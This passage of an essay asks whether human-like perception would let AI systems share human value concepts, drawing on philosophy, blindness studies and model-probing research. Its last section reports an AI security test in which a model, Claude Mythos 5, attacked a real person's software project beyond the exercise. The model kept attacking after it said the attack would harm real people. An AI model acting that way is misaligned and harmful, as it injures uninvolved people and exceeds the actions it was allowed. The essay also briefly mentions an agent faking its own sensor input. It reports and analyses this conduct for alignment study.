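Examples make the second premise more plausible. Väyrynen quotes several from McDowell's supporters in *Shapelessness in Context*. Margaret Little points out that it can be cruel to kick a dog, tease someone who is easily hurt or forget a person when sending out party invitations, while the pain of a spinal tap is not cruel. She says that only the idea of cruelty seems to unite the cruel acts. Simon Kirchin describes a child who badly wants some chocolate. Refusing to share it might be cruel, or kind if the aim is to protect the child's teeth, but sharing it could be kinder if someone has just hurt the child's feelings.

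Philosophers call the idea behind these examples shapelessness. It means the things an evaluative concept covers have nothing in common that anyone could pick out without making evaluations. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, argues that anyone who thinks thick concepts can't be split into parts must accept shapelessness.

Current training methods give AI systems many cases with verdicts attached, which puts the systems in something like the outsider's position. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values. The papers rely heavily on preferences instead, and Smart and colleagues think this risks reducing complicated, culturally specific concepts to choices between two options. If McDowell is right, more of these choices won't be enough for a system to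 learn a value concept unless it also picks up the concept's point.

### Can an outsider learn the pattern?

The philosopher R. M. Hare rejected the second premise. He thought an outsider could notice how new cases resemble old ones and use the resemblance to predict what insiders would say, which is roughly how a trained classifier works. Jackson, Pettit and Smith add that people must pick up some pattern when they learn any concept, because they meet only a limited number of examples yet go on to apply the concept to new cases.

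Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, tests this reply on Wittgenstein's example of games, which seem to have no single feature in common. Suppose the first and second of four games share feature F₁, the second and third share F₂, and the third and fourth share F₃. No feature belongs to all four, but every game has F₁ or F₂ or F₃. Jackson, Pettit and Smith count having at least one of these features as a common pattern. This pattern covers the four known games but not a fifth that resembles the fourth only in a new feature, F₄.

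Tsu also notes that nobody has stated the pattern behind a concept like *game*. If the pattern is too complicated to state, anyone who thinks it exists needs to explain how people with limited minds learn it. This objection is weaker now that neural networks learn to recognise horses from patterns nobody can write down. The argument from learning still has a gap. It shows that learners pick up on some similarity, but people may notice the similarity between a kick and a forgotten invitation only because they already care about being hurt or left out.

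Väyrynen's reply is the most damaging to McDowell because Väyrynen accepts the examples but denies that they reveal anything special about values. Nobody can say what all painful things have in common without using the idea of pain, and *horse* and *red* are also hard to define in other terms. At most, the examples show that cruelty can't be reduced to something else. Machines learn to classify horses, so the lack of a definition for cruelty doesn't prove that they can't learn to classify cruel acts.

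Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka take a middle position, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. They analyse a just distribution as one that is good because of certain features it has as a distribution, without specifying them. An outsider can learn from this that justice concerns who gets what, but to tell which distributions are just, the outsider must know what makes distributions good, or what insiders think does. This analysis divides the concept into parts, which McDowell said nobody could do, and still explains why the descriptive part isn't enough to identify just distributions.

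Even if Hare is right that description and evaluation can be separated in thick concepts, this would do little to show that value concepts are built from perceptual ones, because a description can be free of evaluation without being perceptual. The philosopher Philippa Foot, for example, suggested that an act is rude if it causes offence by showing a lack of respect. Suppose this description is neutral and covers exactly the rude acts. Offence and respect still have no particular look, and the same gesture can be polite in one country and insulting in another.

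Some philosophers compare moral judgment to perception. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mark Platts held that people can know that an act is cowardly simply by looking. This is plausible if they already have the concept and know the circumstances. But a soldier running from a battle may be a coward or may be obeying an order to retreat, and the two can look the same.

### Reflective concepts

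An AI might also fail to share human values because the boundaries of some concepts depend on the mind that uses them. Wentworth has debated this with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI who expects advanced AI to be catastrophic by default. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth looked for the single belief that best explained their disagreement, and guessed that Yudkowsky rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis. Wentworth gave Yudkowsky's position a 10–20% chance of being basically right. He wrote that a 99% chance of doom would be reasonable if it is right, because people could not reliably express any human goal in the AI's own concepts.

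Yudkowsky's reply in the comments was less sweeping than the view Wentworth had described. He would not be surprised if an AI had a distinct concept of electrons, since that concept helps anyone predict the natural world. He expected concepts about possible actions to match less well. He expected the largest differences in reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend partly on facts about the thinker.

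Yudkowsky's example of a reflective concept is "easy to understand." Whether a proof is easy depends on who is reading it, though people tend to treat ease as a property of the proof. An AI without anything like effort might have no such concept. It might instead sort problems by how well each of seven kinds of method works on them. Yudkowsky regards both human values and corrigibility (an AI's willingness to let people correct it) as heavily reflective.

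A concept can be social without being reflective. One commenter listed "appealing" as a reflective concept and "marriage" as a non-reflective one. Marriage depends on customs and records that an outsider can study, although people who give different weight to church and state may disagree about who is married. Ownership of the umbrella is similar. Harm is more reflective because it includes suffering. According to another comment in the thread, much of what people value is their own experience, such as being happy or free from pain.

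Several commenters objected that an AI can learn about a concept without using it as people do. Someone studying intelligent aliens could learn what the aliens consider easy, and even what they consider ethical, without sharing either standard. An AI that predicts human behaviour well might also have to represent people's goals.

Wentworth replied along similar lines about a year and a half later, agreeing that an AI wouldn't use "easy to understand" for its own purposes the way humans do. But Wentworth thought "easy for a human to understand" might be a natural concept for any mind that models people, and doubted that corrigibility has to be reflective. Elsewhere, Wentworth has put the chance that the things people care about are natural abstractions at 85% or more, but was less sure that human values themselves are.

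Colour gives Wentworth's side some support. What counts as red depends on human eyes as well as on light, yet models have learned much of how people arrange colours, as GPT-4o's ratings of rocks showed. A concept can therefore depend on human minds and still be learnable from human judgments. But colour is an easy case, because people mostly agree about it and have left a vast record of their judgments. A commenter defending Yudkowsky's position argued that problems would start when no person is present to judge, because the AI would then have to rely on its own internal stand-in for human approval, which might differ from actual approval in untested ways.

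### How far each view goes

Each of these positions allows a different step from shared perception towards shared values.

| If this view is right | An AI with human-like perception could | It would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Barsalou: concepts re-run experience | share the sensory part of *harm* | something like human feelings |
| Gärdenfors: concepts are regions in a space | start from the same dimensions | dimensions for permission, ownership and intention |
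| Blair: distress anchors concern | recognise a cry or a frightened face | a reason to be moved by it |
| McDowell: outsiders can't follow thick concepts | see the cases that insiders discuss | the insiders' concerns, or a way to imagine them |
| Hare: outsiders can learn from similar cases | extend verdicts when the relevant facts are visible | the facts that a camera misses |
| Yudkowsky: values are reflective | share concepts of ordinary objects | concepts whose boundaries depend on human minds |
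| Wentworth: many minds find the same concepts | learn the things people care about, as an AI with other senses also could | enough evidence about people to model their values |

None of them supports inferring shared values directly from shared perception. Human-like perception would be hardest to replace if it were part of what value concepts mean, because an AI without it could then imitate how people use the words but not share their meaning. The view that perception is part of the meaning is reasonable for pain, and so for some kinds of harm. It is hard to defend for theft and consent, since the same footage can show a wrong or an innocent act. If perception is only one of the things that help people learn those concepts, an AI might learn them as well or better from what people say and write about them.

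## Can social and moral concepts be learned with little perception?

Studying people who are blind from birth is one way to test how far concepts depend on perception, and philosophers proposed it long before anyone tried it. *Insights into the origins of knowledge from the cognitive neuroscience of blindness* (Bedny and Saxe, 2012) quotes a thought experiment by Ibn Tufayl, a twelfth-century Andalusian scholar, about a blind man who knows a city so well that he walks through it without a guide and recognises everyone he meets. He knows colours only from descriptions, but when he gains his sight, nothing he sees contradicts what he believed. John Locke was more pessimistic and thought a blind person might learn to call marigolds yellow while taking "yellow" to mean their texture.

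### What people born blind know about seeing

Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2019), in *There’s more to “sparkle” than meets the eye*, compared 25 adults who were blind from birth with 22 sighted adults. Each participant spent six to eight hours rating about 2,000 pairs of verbs for similarity of meaning on a scale from 1 to 7. The list included most of the common English verbs for looking, such as *peek* and *stare*, and for giving off light, such as *glow* and *flash*. Another 266 sighted people rated the same pairs as a reference.

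For verbs of looking, the blind group's average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the reference group's, compared with 0.84 for the sighted group's. For verbs of light, the correlations were 0.93 for the blind group and 0.91 for the sighted group. Both groups separated quick looks from long ones and arranged the light verbs by how intense and steady the light is. *Flash* was close to *blaze* in intensity and to *twinkle* in being intermittent.

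The two groups did differ on verbs of touch and sound, where blind people agreed with one another more than sighted people did. Bedny and her co-authors suggest that blind people use these verbs more often in conversation and so settle on more uniform meanings. They doubt that sharper hearing or touch explains the difference.

Locke could reply that the blind participants knew only which words tend to occur together. The researchers think this is unlikely, partly because ratings like these predict how people do on other tasks, such as sorting things into categories. They also cite an earlier experiment by Landau and Gleitman, in which a blind four-year-old held out her hands when told to look, but hid an object in her pocket when asked to stop her mother from seeing it. The child understood that sighted people get information in a way she could not, and she could use this to predict what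 her mother would know.

People born blind know less about some details of how things look. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked 20 blind and 20 sighted people to sort cards with the names of 30 animals by the animals' shape, skin texture and colour. They also measured how easily sighted people could put each property into words, using an index that is higher when people describe things with the same few words.

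| Property | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | How easily sighted people put it into words |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind people did worst on colour, the easiest property to describe, whereas they should have done best on it if they learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions. The researchers conclude that blind people mostly infer how an animal looks from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. Someone who knows that a bat is a mammal that flies can work out that it has fur and is shaped rather like a bird. This reasoning helps much less with colour, since nothing about being a flamingo implies being pink.

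These correlations compare group averages, which hide some variation. Individual blind people agreed with the sighted group less than individual sighted people did, and the difference was clear for texture and colour. When participants ranked animals by size, the two groups' average orders were nearly identical, but blind people distinguished between fewer pairs. According to *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations*, both groups judged elephants larger than bears, but only sighted people judged bears larger than cows.

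People can also know a visual fact without treating it as important. Kim and her co-authors mention earlier research in which blind people who knew that bananas are yellow still gave colour less weight than sighted people did when judging how alike things are.

*Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025) found people using a social concept to work out a visual fact. The study asked 19 people born blind and 59 sighted people how many colours various objects were likely to have. The objects came in 30 pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, and in each pair only one object had a purpose that having many colours would serve. Blind people's estimates agreed well with those of sighted people (an average correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.72 between sighted people). Asked to explain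 an answer, one blind participant said that fairy tale books are for children and that colours catch a child's attention, while a sighted participant remembered the books at home.

Here blind people inferred how the book looked from what its maker intended. If abstract concepts are built from perceptual ones, as the theory holds, we would expect people to infer intentions from how things look instead. Many moral concepts support similar inferences. Someone who knows what ownership is can infer that an owner may lend a thing, sell it or complain when it disappears. In that respect *theft* is more like the shape of a bat than the colour of a flamingo, so blindness should hinder learning it only slightly.

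### Other minds and moral judgment without sight

Research on blind people's social understanding mostly supports this expectation, though less of it is about morality. Bedny, Pascual-Leone and Saxe (2009), in *Growing up blind does not change the neural bases*, studied theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think and want. They scanned the brains of 10 blind and 22 sighted adults listening to stories, some about people's thoughts and some about physical events. Stories about thoughts engaged the same brain regions in both groups. The researchers conclude that theory of mind develops from innate factors and from experiences that the brain represents abstractly, without tying them to one sense.

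*Social cognition in the blind brain* (Arioli, Ricciardi and Cattaneo, 2020) combined 17 brain-imaging studies of 212 people who were blind from an early age. The tasks, which included recognising voices, hearing footsteps and feeling models of faces, activated much of the network that sighted people use when they watch others act, although the activity was more concentrated in the left half of the brain. Shared brain regions are only indirect evidence of shared concepts, because two people can use the same region and reach different conclusions about what someone meant.

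Behaviour is more informative, but the evidence for children is mixed. Arioli and colleagues cite several studies in which blind children had trouble understanding other people's thoughts and feelings, while blind adults did about as well as sighted ones. They suggest that language may help blind people catch up. *Exploring Theory of Mind Use in Blind Adults During Natural Communication* gives another explanation. In recent research, the delays were more specific to children whose blindness had a neural cause, and children with a condition of the eyes alone did as well as sighted children. Some of the difficulty may therefore come from the underlying condition rather than the lack of sight.

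*Moral and cognitive reasoning features in congenitally blind children* tests moral reasoning directly in children aged 6 to 12. Blind children developed more slowly than sighted children in both moral and general reasoning, but their thinking about retributive justice (how to punish people) and distributive justice (how to share things among people) seemed to develop in the same way. This single comparison from the 1980s is weak evidence, but it covers fairness, one of the concepts the argument about perception depends on.

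Adults' memories of disgust also suggest that moral feeling doesn't need visual material. *The role of visual experience in the production of emotional facial expressions* describes a study in which Galati and Cattaneo asked 19 people born blind, 21 with impaired vision and 20 sighted people to recall emotional episodes from daily life. Sighted people mostly traced disgust to things they had seen, while blind people mostly traced it to someone's bad behaviour, such as refusing to help them. For fear, sighted people recalled dangers to others as often as dangers to themselves, while blind people recalled only dangers to themselves. This may be because people often learn that someone else is in danger by seeing it. If so, lack of sight would change which situations a person notices, even if the person judges them by the same standards.

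Trust seems to depend little on sight when the relevant facts are available in another form. In *Direct reciprocity and reputation shape trust decisions similarly* (Arioli, Ferrari and colleagues, 2024), blind and sighted people played a spoken investment game over several rounds. They decided how much money to give partners who had good or bad reputations and who behaved selfishly or cooperatively. Reputation and past behaviour influenced both groups similarly.

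Moral judgments often depend on what someone could have known. For instance, whether taking a stranger's umbrella is theft may depend on whether the taker could see the name on the handle. In *Contribution of first-person sensory experience to thinking about seeing*, 18 blind and 18 sighted people judged what an observer would learn about a person by looking. Both groups thought that hair colour is easier to make out than eye colour, and that a long look from nearby reveals more than a glance from far away. The blind participants' answers about vision varied more from person to person. Blind people seem to understand the general principles of seeing but to be less sure of the particulars.

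This research makes it hard to argue that people need vision to acquire human social concepts, but it doesn't show that they could do so without any perception. People who are blind from birth hear laughter and crying, feel a hug or a blow, get hungry and tired, and grow up in families who correct them when they take another child's toy. On Blair's theory, moral concern is based on a victim's distress, which a cry would convey as well as a sad face. Blind people also have human brains, which may have an innate capacity to reason about other minds. A vision model has almost none of this. If blind people understand cruelty without sight, and image models don't understand it with something like sight, then what the models lack is probably among these experiences and capacities.

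### Concepts from text alone

Language models that learn only from text lack these other senses too. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, asked four models to rate about 4,400 words on 18 scales that people had already used. Seven scales cover qualities with no direct link to a particular sense or movement, such as how good or bad a thing is (valence), how exciting it is and how easy it is to imagine. Six measure how strongly people experience the thing through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell or sensations inside the body. The other five cover movements of the hands, feet, mouth, head and torso.

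People disagree with one another, so Xu and colleagues used the agreement between two people as the standard for the models. The table counts the scales on which they found no evidence that a model and a person agreed less than two people did.

| Model | Training, according to the study | General scales (of 7) | Sensory scales (of 6) | Movement scales (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
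| PaLM | text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | text and images | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Valence is the scale closest to values, and both text-only models met the standard on it. The correlation between GPT-3.5's valence ratings and people's average ratings was 0.90. All four models' valence ratings agreed with individual people's ratings more than people's ratings agreed with each other. Like the high scores of the AligNet models, this shows that the models predict the typical answer well, not that they are better judges of good and bad than people are.

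The text-only models did much worse on sensations inside the body. On this scale, GPT-3.5's agreement with people was 1.84 standard deviations below the human standard, and PaLM's was 3.46 below. This matters for the concept of harm, because harm includes pain, hunger and fear. A model could know that people call torture terrible but have only a poor idea of what it does to the body. The ratings don't show whether a model needs a better one to apply the word correctly.

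Xu and colleagues tested whether images helped by comparing each image-trained model with the text-only model from the same company. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most on scales closely related to vision, such as how easily people can imagine a thing. A scale's link with vision accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement for the GPT models and 26% for Gemini and PaLM.

This is suggestive, but GPT-4 and Gemini differ from the older models in much more than images, and the researchers acknowledge that they couldn't isolate the effect of images. Human ratings of taste and sight are almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.01), so images should help little with taste. Yet when Xu and colleagues compared models with individual people, GPT-4 had nearly closed the gap on taste, from 2.79 standard deviations to 0.05, a larger change than for sight. More text or a larger model could explain this better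 than images can. In Google's models, images had no obvious benefit for bodily sensations, where Gemini was further from people than PaLM.

It isn't clear which models count as text-only. Hauptman and colleagues also gave their question about colours to a version of GPT-4 they describe as trained only on text, but Xu and colleagues classify GPT-4 as trained on text and images, and OpenAI has published few details of its training. In the colour study, GPT-4's estimates had an average correlation of 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted people. It also gave more colours to objects whose purpose called for them. Its estimates of the differences within each pair of objects correlated with those of blind people (0.60) but not reliably with those of sighted people (0.23). These figures are rough because there were only 30 pairs, but they fit the idea that GPT-4 and blind people both depended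 on language where sighted people could use memory.

Engineers may not need cameras or robot bodies to give language models the sensory knowledge they lack. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* (2026) describes a study by Wu and colleagues, which found that further training on a sample of human sensory ratings substantially improved a language model's ratings. Human judgments improved the model's match with people without giving it a new sense, as they did for SigLIP in the AligNet experiments.

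A model can rate the word *justice* as good without being able to tell whether a particular division of property was fair. The chat models that Wynn and colleagues tested mostly avoided immoral actions, but a description such as "stealing a quarter" already contains the concept of stealing, which a camera would not capture.

How people picture a situation may also affect their moral judgments. In *The perspective-simulating mind*, a 2026 study, 156 people each judged one of two versions of the trolley problem, in which someone can save several people by sacrificing one. The sacrifice meant either flipping a switch or pushing a person off a footbridge. People found flipping the switch far more acceptable. In the footbridge case, their judgments were also associated with whether they had pictured the scene through their own eyes or from outside. The study didn't control how people pictured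 the scene, so the imagery may not have caused the judgments. If it did, an AI without anything like visual imagery might disagree with people about some dilemmas even if it shared their concepts of killing and saving. It would then be unclear whether the AI was mistaken or people's imagery had misled them.

Success with text is also weak evidence about whether perception matters in general, partly because nearly all the text that language models learn from was written by people with bodies and senses. When a text-only model learns that betrayal hurts, it relies on those writers' experience. Its success shows that an AI can learn much about social concepts without perceiving anything itself, provided it learns from others who do perceive. Whether such concepts could have arisen among beings who never felt anything remains an open question.

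The other reason is the amount of text. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3's training data would take a person 20,000 years to read. A child learns what *unfair* means from a tiny fraction of that, perhaps because the child can see who got the bigger slice of cake. Perception could make learning much more efficient without being necessary. This is a modest advantage for companies that already have vast collections of text, but it would be more important for a robot that has to learn one household's customs from a few weeks of experience.

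### Social concepts that people can partly see

The best case for perception comes from social concepts that are partly visible. People can often tell within seconds whether two strangers are comforting each other or quarrelling. Garcia and Isik (2026), in *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, tested whether video models can do the same. They collected 49,484 judgments from 245 participants, using 250 three-second clips of two people in everyday situations. For each judgment, a participant watched three clips without captions and picked the odd one out.

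The researchers then measured how closely each model's similarities between clips matched people's. Their score is the square of the rank correlation, and noise in the human data limits it to about 0.21. The best unmodified video model scored 0.124, while MPNet, a language model that received only written captions of the clips, scored 0.134. V-JEPA 2, a video model trained on roughly a million hours of video, scored only 0.087. In an earlier benchmark, Garcia, McMahon and colleagues also found that language models explain people's social judgments better than vision models do.

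Garcia and Isik retrained several models on judgments of 200 of the clips, changing less than 2% of each model's parameters. Their method combines two training signals. One uses single judgments. If people paired clip *i* with clip *j* and rejected clip *k*, the model receives the penalty

max(0, *d*(*i*, *j*) − *d*(*i*, *k*) + 0.2),

where *d* is one minus the cosine similarity of two clips. Suppose, with made-up figures, that two clips show people comforting each other in different rooms, and a third shows a quarrel in the same room as the first. A model that attends to the furniture might put the two comforting clips 0.5 apart and the first clip only 0.3 from the quarrel. The penalty is then 0.5 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.4. It reaches zero only when the comforting clips are closer together than the first clip and the quarrel, by at least 0.2. The other signal rewards the model when its distances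 across a larger set of clips correlate with people's. The table gives scores on the 50 clips that the researchers left out of training.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 0.087 | 0.172 |
| V-JEPA 2.1 (a smaller model) | 0.058 | 0.165 |
| TimeSformer | 0.102 | 0.162 |
| VideoMAE | 0.087 | 0.124 |
| MPNet, from captions | 0.134 | – |

Three of these four models overtook the caption model, and V-JEPA 2 reached about 80% of the highest possible score. VideoMAE remained below the caption model, so the paper's claim that the method closes the gap across different models is a little too strong.

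The retraining also helped with material that looked nothing like the clips. Garcia and Isik tested V-JEPA 2.1 on PHASE, a set of animations where simple shapes help, hinder, chase or ignore each other. They used the model's vectors for 400 animations to train a small classifier to label each animation friendly, neutral or hostile. On 100 new animations, accuracy rose from 55% with the original model to 81% with the retrained one, close to the 83% agreement between people. The shapes have no faces or bodies, so the model must have relied on how they moved relative to each other. *Hindering* is a concept with some moral weight, and this is good evidence that a system can learn to recognise simple cases of it by watching.

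The study supports training models on people's social judgments of similarity, but leaves open whether a general perceptual match would have helped. The models' input was purely visual, and they seem to have already contained much of the relevant information, since small changes to them were enough. They lacked information about which of it matters to people, and the human judgments supplied that. Those judgments were social by design, because participants were instructed to focus on what the people in the clips were doing. The study didn't include a model retrained on judgments of plain visual likeness, such as those in THINGS.

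Most of what the models gained was also in the captions. For V-JEPA 2.1, the share of variation in human judgments that both the model and the captions could explain rose from 0.03 to 0.11, while the share that only the model could explain rose from 0.02 to 0.04. The smaller increase may reflect social cues that people see but don't put into captions, such as the way someone leans towards a friend.

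Garcia and Isik also trained V-JEPA 2.1 to copy MPNet's similarities between captions instead of human judgments, and it scored only 0.123. They take this to rule out the possibility that the gains from human judgments came only from information that captions also contain. The result does show that training on these captions worked less well than training on human judgments. But a model that copied MPNet perfectly would score only 0.134, and each caption was a single sentence, so longer descriptions of the same clips might have taught the model more.

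After retraining, V-JEPA 2.1's vectors also made it easier to predict how positive, intense and unequal in power each interaction was. Unequal power matters for consent, as with the employee who fears a manager. Three seconds of video can show one person looming over another, but not that the other person's job is at stake. Seeing dominance would give an AI one useful clue about consent, but it would still need to learn about jobs, threats and promises in some other way.

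Garcia and Isik suggest that captions do well because they record such facts, and contrast "friends boxing for fun" with "strangers fighting angrily". The punches may look much the same, but the writer of the first caption has concluded from the smiles, the pauses or the gloves that both people agreed to the fight. A video model that detects the same signs could often reach the same conclusion, while a model with no access to the scene would need a description of it. Perception provides evidence here about a particular case, but a model can use that evidence only if it has learned, from people's judgments or words, that agreeing to a fight makes a moral difference.

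## What would shared concepts leave unsolved?

Even if an AI shared people's concepts, including harm and consent as well as colours and shapes, it might replace them as it learned more about the world. Goals that people had stated using the old concepts could then lose their meaning. The AI might also understand what harm is but ignore it when deciding what to do.

### When an AI's concepts change

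In Sotala's two-dimensional world, the rule about the forbidden rectangle became ambiguous once someone discovered height. More examples from that world can't resolve the ambiguity, because height is zero in all of them. An AI might face the same problem if it acquired what Sotala called alien concepts, which depend on senses or ways of thinking that people lack. For example, an AI told to stay inside a box might later gain an intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics and find a way out that didn't count as leaving under its new concepts.

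*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) uses the term "ontological crisis" for what an AI faces when its goal is defined in one ontology and it now believes another. De Blanc's example is an agent that knows only classical physics and has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model that doesn't include atoms, it no longer knows what to aim for.

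Engineers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's sensory input, which stays the same when the agent's model of the world changes. De Blanc rejects this because people care about the world itself and because an agent with such a goal may tamper with its own input. For example, a SmartVault that only had to keep a diamond on the screen could show a photograph of one instead.

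De Blanc proposes translating the goal instead. A utility function *U*₀ gives a value to each state in the old ontology. A map φ gives, for each state *s* in the new ontology, the probability that it corresponds to each old state *o*. The value of the new state is then

*U*₁(*s*) = Σ φ(*o* | *s*) × *U*₀(*o*),

where the sum runs over all the old states. To find φ, de Blanc looks for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that let either model stand in for the other. The agent should be able to translate its present state into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, translate the result back, and get nearly what the new model predicts. The two models should also predict the same sensor readings.

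De Blanc tried this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor with four places and then discovers that there are five. The agent can move left or right and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. The table shows the best map that de Blanc's program found. The last column applies the map to a goal that de Blanc didn't consider, standing in the second place from the left.

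| Place in the new corridor | Corresponding place in the old one | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is the second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal survives the change intact, largely because the agent can see when it has reached the end. The second place looks like every other place in the middle, and the method has to give half the value to a place that whoever set the goal might consider perfect or worthless. Shared perception could therefore help preserve goals that people can state in terms of visible things, but it would help less with ownership or consent, which don't look like anything in particular.

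De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, and it would take too much computation for a large ontology. It also assumes that the agent's sensors stay the same. De Blanc leaves replacing sensors as an open problem, so the method doesn't cover an AI that gains a new sense, one of the cases that worried Sotala.

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem is somewhat reassuring because Alice and Bob could be the same AI before and after it improves its model. If an old concept was a natural latent, any new latent that fully explains the same observables must determine it. But the theorem applies only if the old and new models make the same predictions about those observables, and an AI often changes its model because the old one predicted badly.

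### Do more capable models see less like people?

Some researchers think models already drift away from human concepts as they get better at their tasks. Lomasov and colleagues studied a chess-playing transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It has 270 million parameters and plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They chose six concepts that chess experts use, such as control of the centre and the knight outpost (a secure square deep in the opponent's territory). They trained probes on layers 2, 5, 10 and 15 of the network's 18 layers to detect whether a position illustrates a given concept.

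In the early layers, the best probes reached up to 85% accuracy. By layer 15, accuracy had mostly fallen to between 50% and 65%, compared with 50% for guessing. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the representations that help win games diverge from those that match human thinking.

The experiment compared the layers of one finished network, so it doesn't show that a network loses human concepts as it gets stronger. All the layers contribute to the same move, and the last ones can drop anything about the position that no longer affects the choice of move. To test for such a loss, researchers would have to probe weaker and stronger networks, or one network at several stages of training. The high scores in early layers are also hard to interpret without results from an untrained network. Whether a knight stands on an outpost depends only on where the pieces are, so a probe might detect it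 in almost any accurate record of the board.

The results also depend on the type of probe. On standard positions, one type scored between 57% and 67%, while a simpler type scored between 71% and 82%. The lower-scoring probe receives more of the network's activity and could in principle copy the simpler one by ignoring the extra input, so its low scores must come from the difficulty of training it. A low score in a deep layer could likewise mean that the probe missed a concept that was there.

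Lomasov and colleagues also tested whether the match holds in unfamiliar situations. They collected 240 positions from Chess960, a version of chess that shuffles the starting places of the pieces behind the pawns, making memorised openings useless. Probes trained on standard positions were 1 to 12 percentage points less accurate on the Chess960 positions, with an average drop of 7.6. Only four of the 18 combinations of concept and probe lost more than 10 points, although the study's abstract gives a drop of 10–20%. The network also plays Chess960 much worse than ordinary chess. In this comparison, a poorer match with human concepts went with poorer play, whereas a trade-off would pair it with better play.

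*Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues, 2025) compared separately trained networks, which is a better test of whether ability and human-likeness conflict. The team took image classifiers from a public collection of more than 50,000, measured how far each network's vector moved when a photograph was distorted, and correlated this with people's ratings of how different the photograph looked. More accurate classifiers consistently matched people's ratings less well, as did larger networks and networks that had seen the same pictures more times. Increasing the number of different pictures from 1.3 million to 13 million made little difference if the total number of viewings stayed the same.

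The team attributes the effect of repeated viewing to overfitting, where a network learns the peculiarities of its training pictures. This explanation is doubtful, because two standard remedies for overfitting, augmentation (altering the training pictures) and regularisation (restricting what the network can learn), also reduced the match.

The training objective may be a better explanation. A slightly blurred parrot is still a parrot, so a classifier benefits from ignoring the blur, but the people in this experiment had to notice it. Von Kügelgen and colleagues' theorem describes a similar effect, in which training on altered copies of a picture removes whatever the alterations change. If so, a classifier becomes less human-like on this test because it gets better at a task where the visible damage is irrelevant.

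If that is right, a different training objective should give a different result, and sometimes it does. AligNet training brought models closer to people on broad categories and improved their one-shot learning and accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of picture. Mehta and Bonner changed how well a network matched people by changing only the labels on its training photographs. These gains concern how models relate kinds of things to each other, and AligNet training hardly changed how well models agreed with people about distorted images. So a model can become more like people in one respect while staying the same or becoming less like them in another.

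Engineers can also add human-likeness to the objective directly, by training a model to minimise

task error + λ × mismatch with people's judgments,

where λ sets how much a closer match is worth. If two solutions perform the task equally well, even a tiny λ selects the more human one at no cost. If the best solution needs concepts that people lack, a close match will cost some performance. AligNet's gains come from tasks on which people's sense of similarity had something to add. In chess, the grandmasters had something to learn from AlphaZero, and a version of it that could use only human concepts would probably play worse.

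Whether an AI's concepts drift away from people's therefore seems to depend largely on what its training rewards. An AI that surpasses people in some field will probably gain concepts they don't have, but it doesn't have to lose the ones it shared with them. Developers of a more capable AI would need to know whether a match lasts through a long period of further training for some other purpose, and none of these studies tested that.

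### Knowing that an attack would harm someone

In the formula from the robot experiments, *R* = θ · Φ, an AI can have harm among its features Φ and still give it zero weight in θ. A security incident in 2026 let researchers study a gap of this kind between what a model could say about harm and what it did.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing models' cybersecurity skills when some of the models acted against real people outside the exercise. In the most serious case, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack a software project run by someone unconnected to the test. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted. AISI had given the models internet access, as it normally did at the time, and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*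 (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended limits in 9 of 43 runs.

During the incident, Mythos 5 described the person it was targeting as a simulated part of the exercise. If that was an honest mistake about who was real, better information should have stopped the attack. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by editing the written summary of past work that a model relies on during long tasks. They added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the target was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet connection was real. They then either let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet, or asked it directly about the target.

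With about four clarifications about who would be hurt, Mythos 5 began to say more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the target was real, three models, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap between answers and behaviour.

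A lack of concern is one explanation, but some of the decisions may not have involved the concept of harm at all. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. A long technical task may not bring up the concept the way a direct question does.

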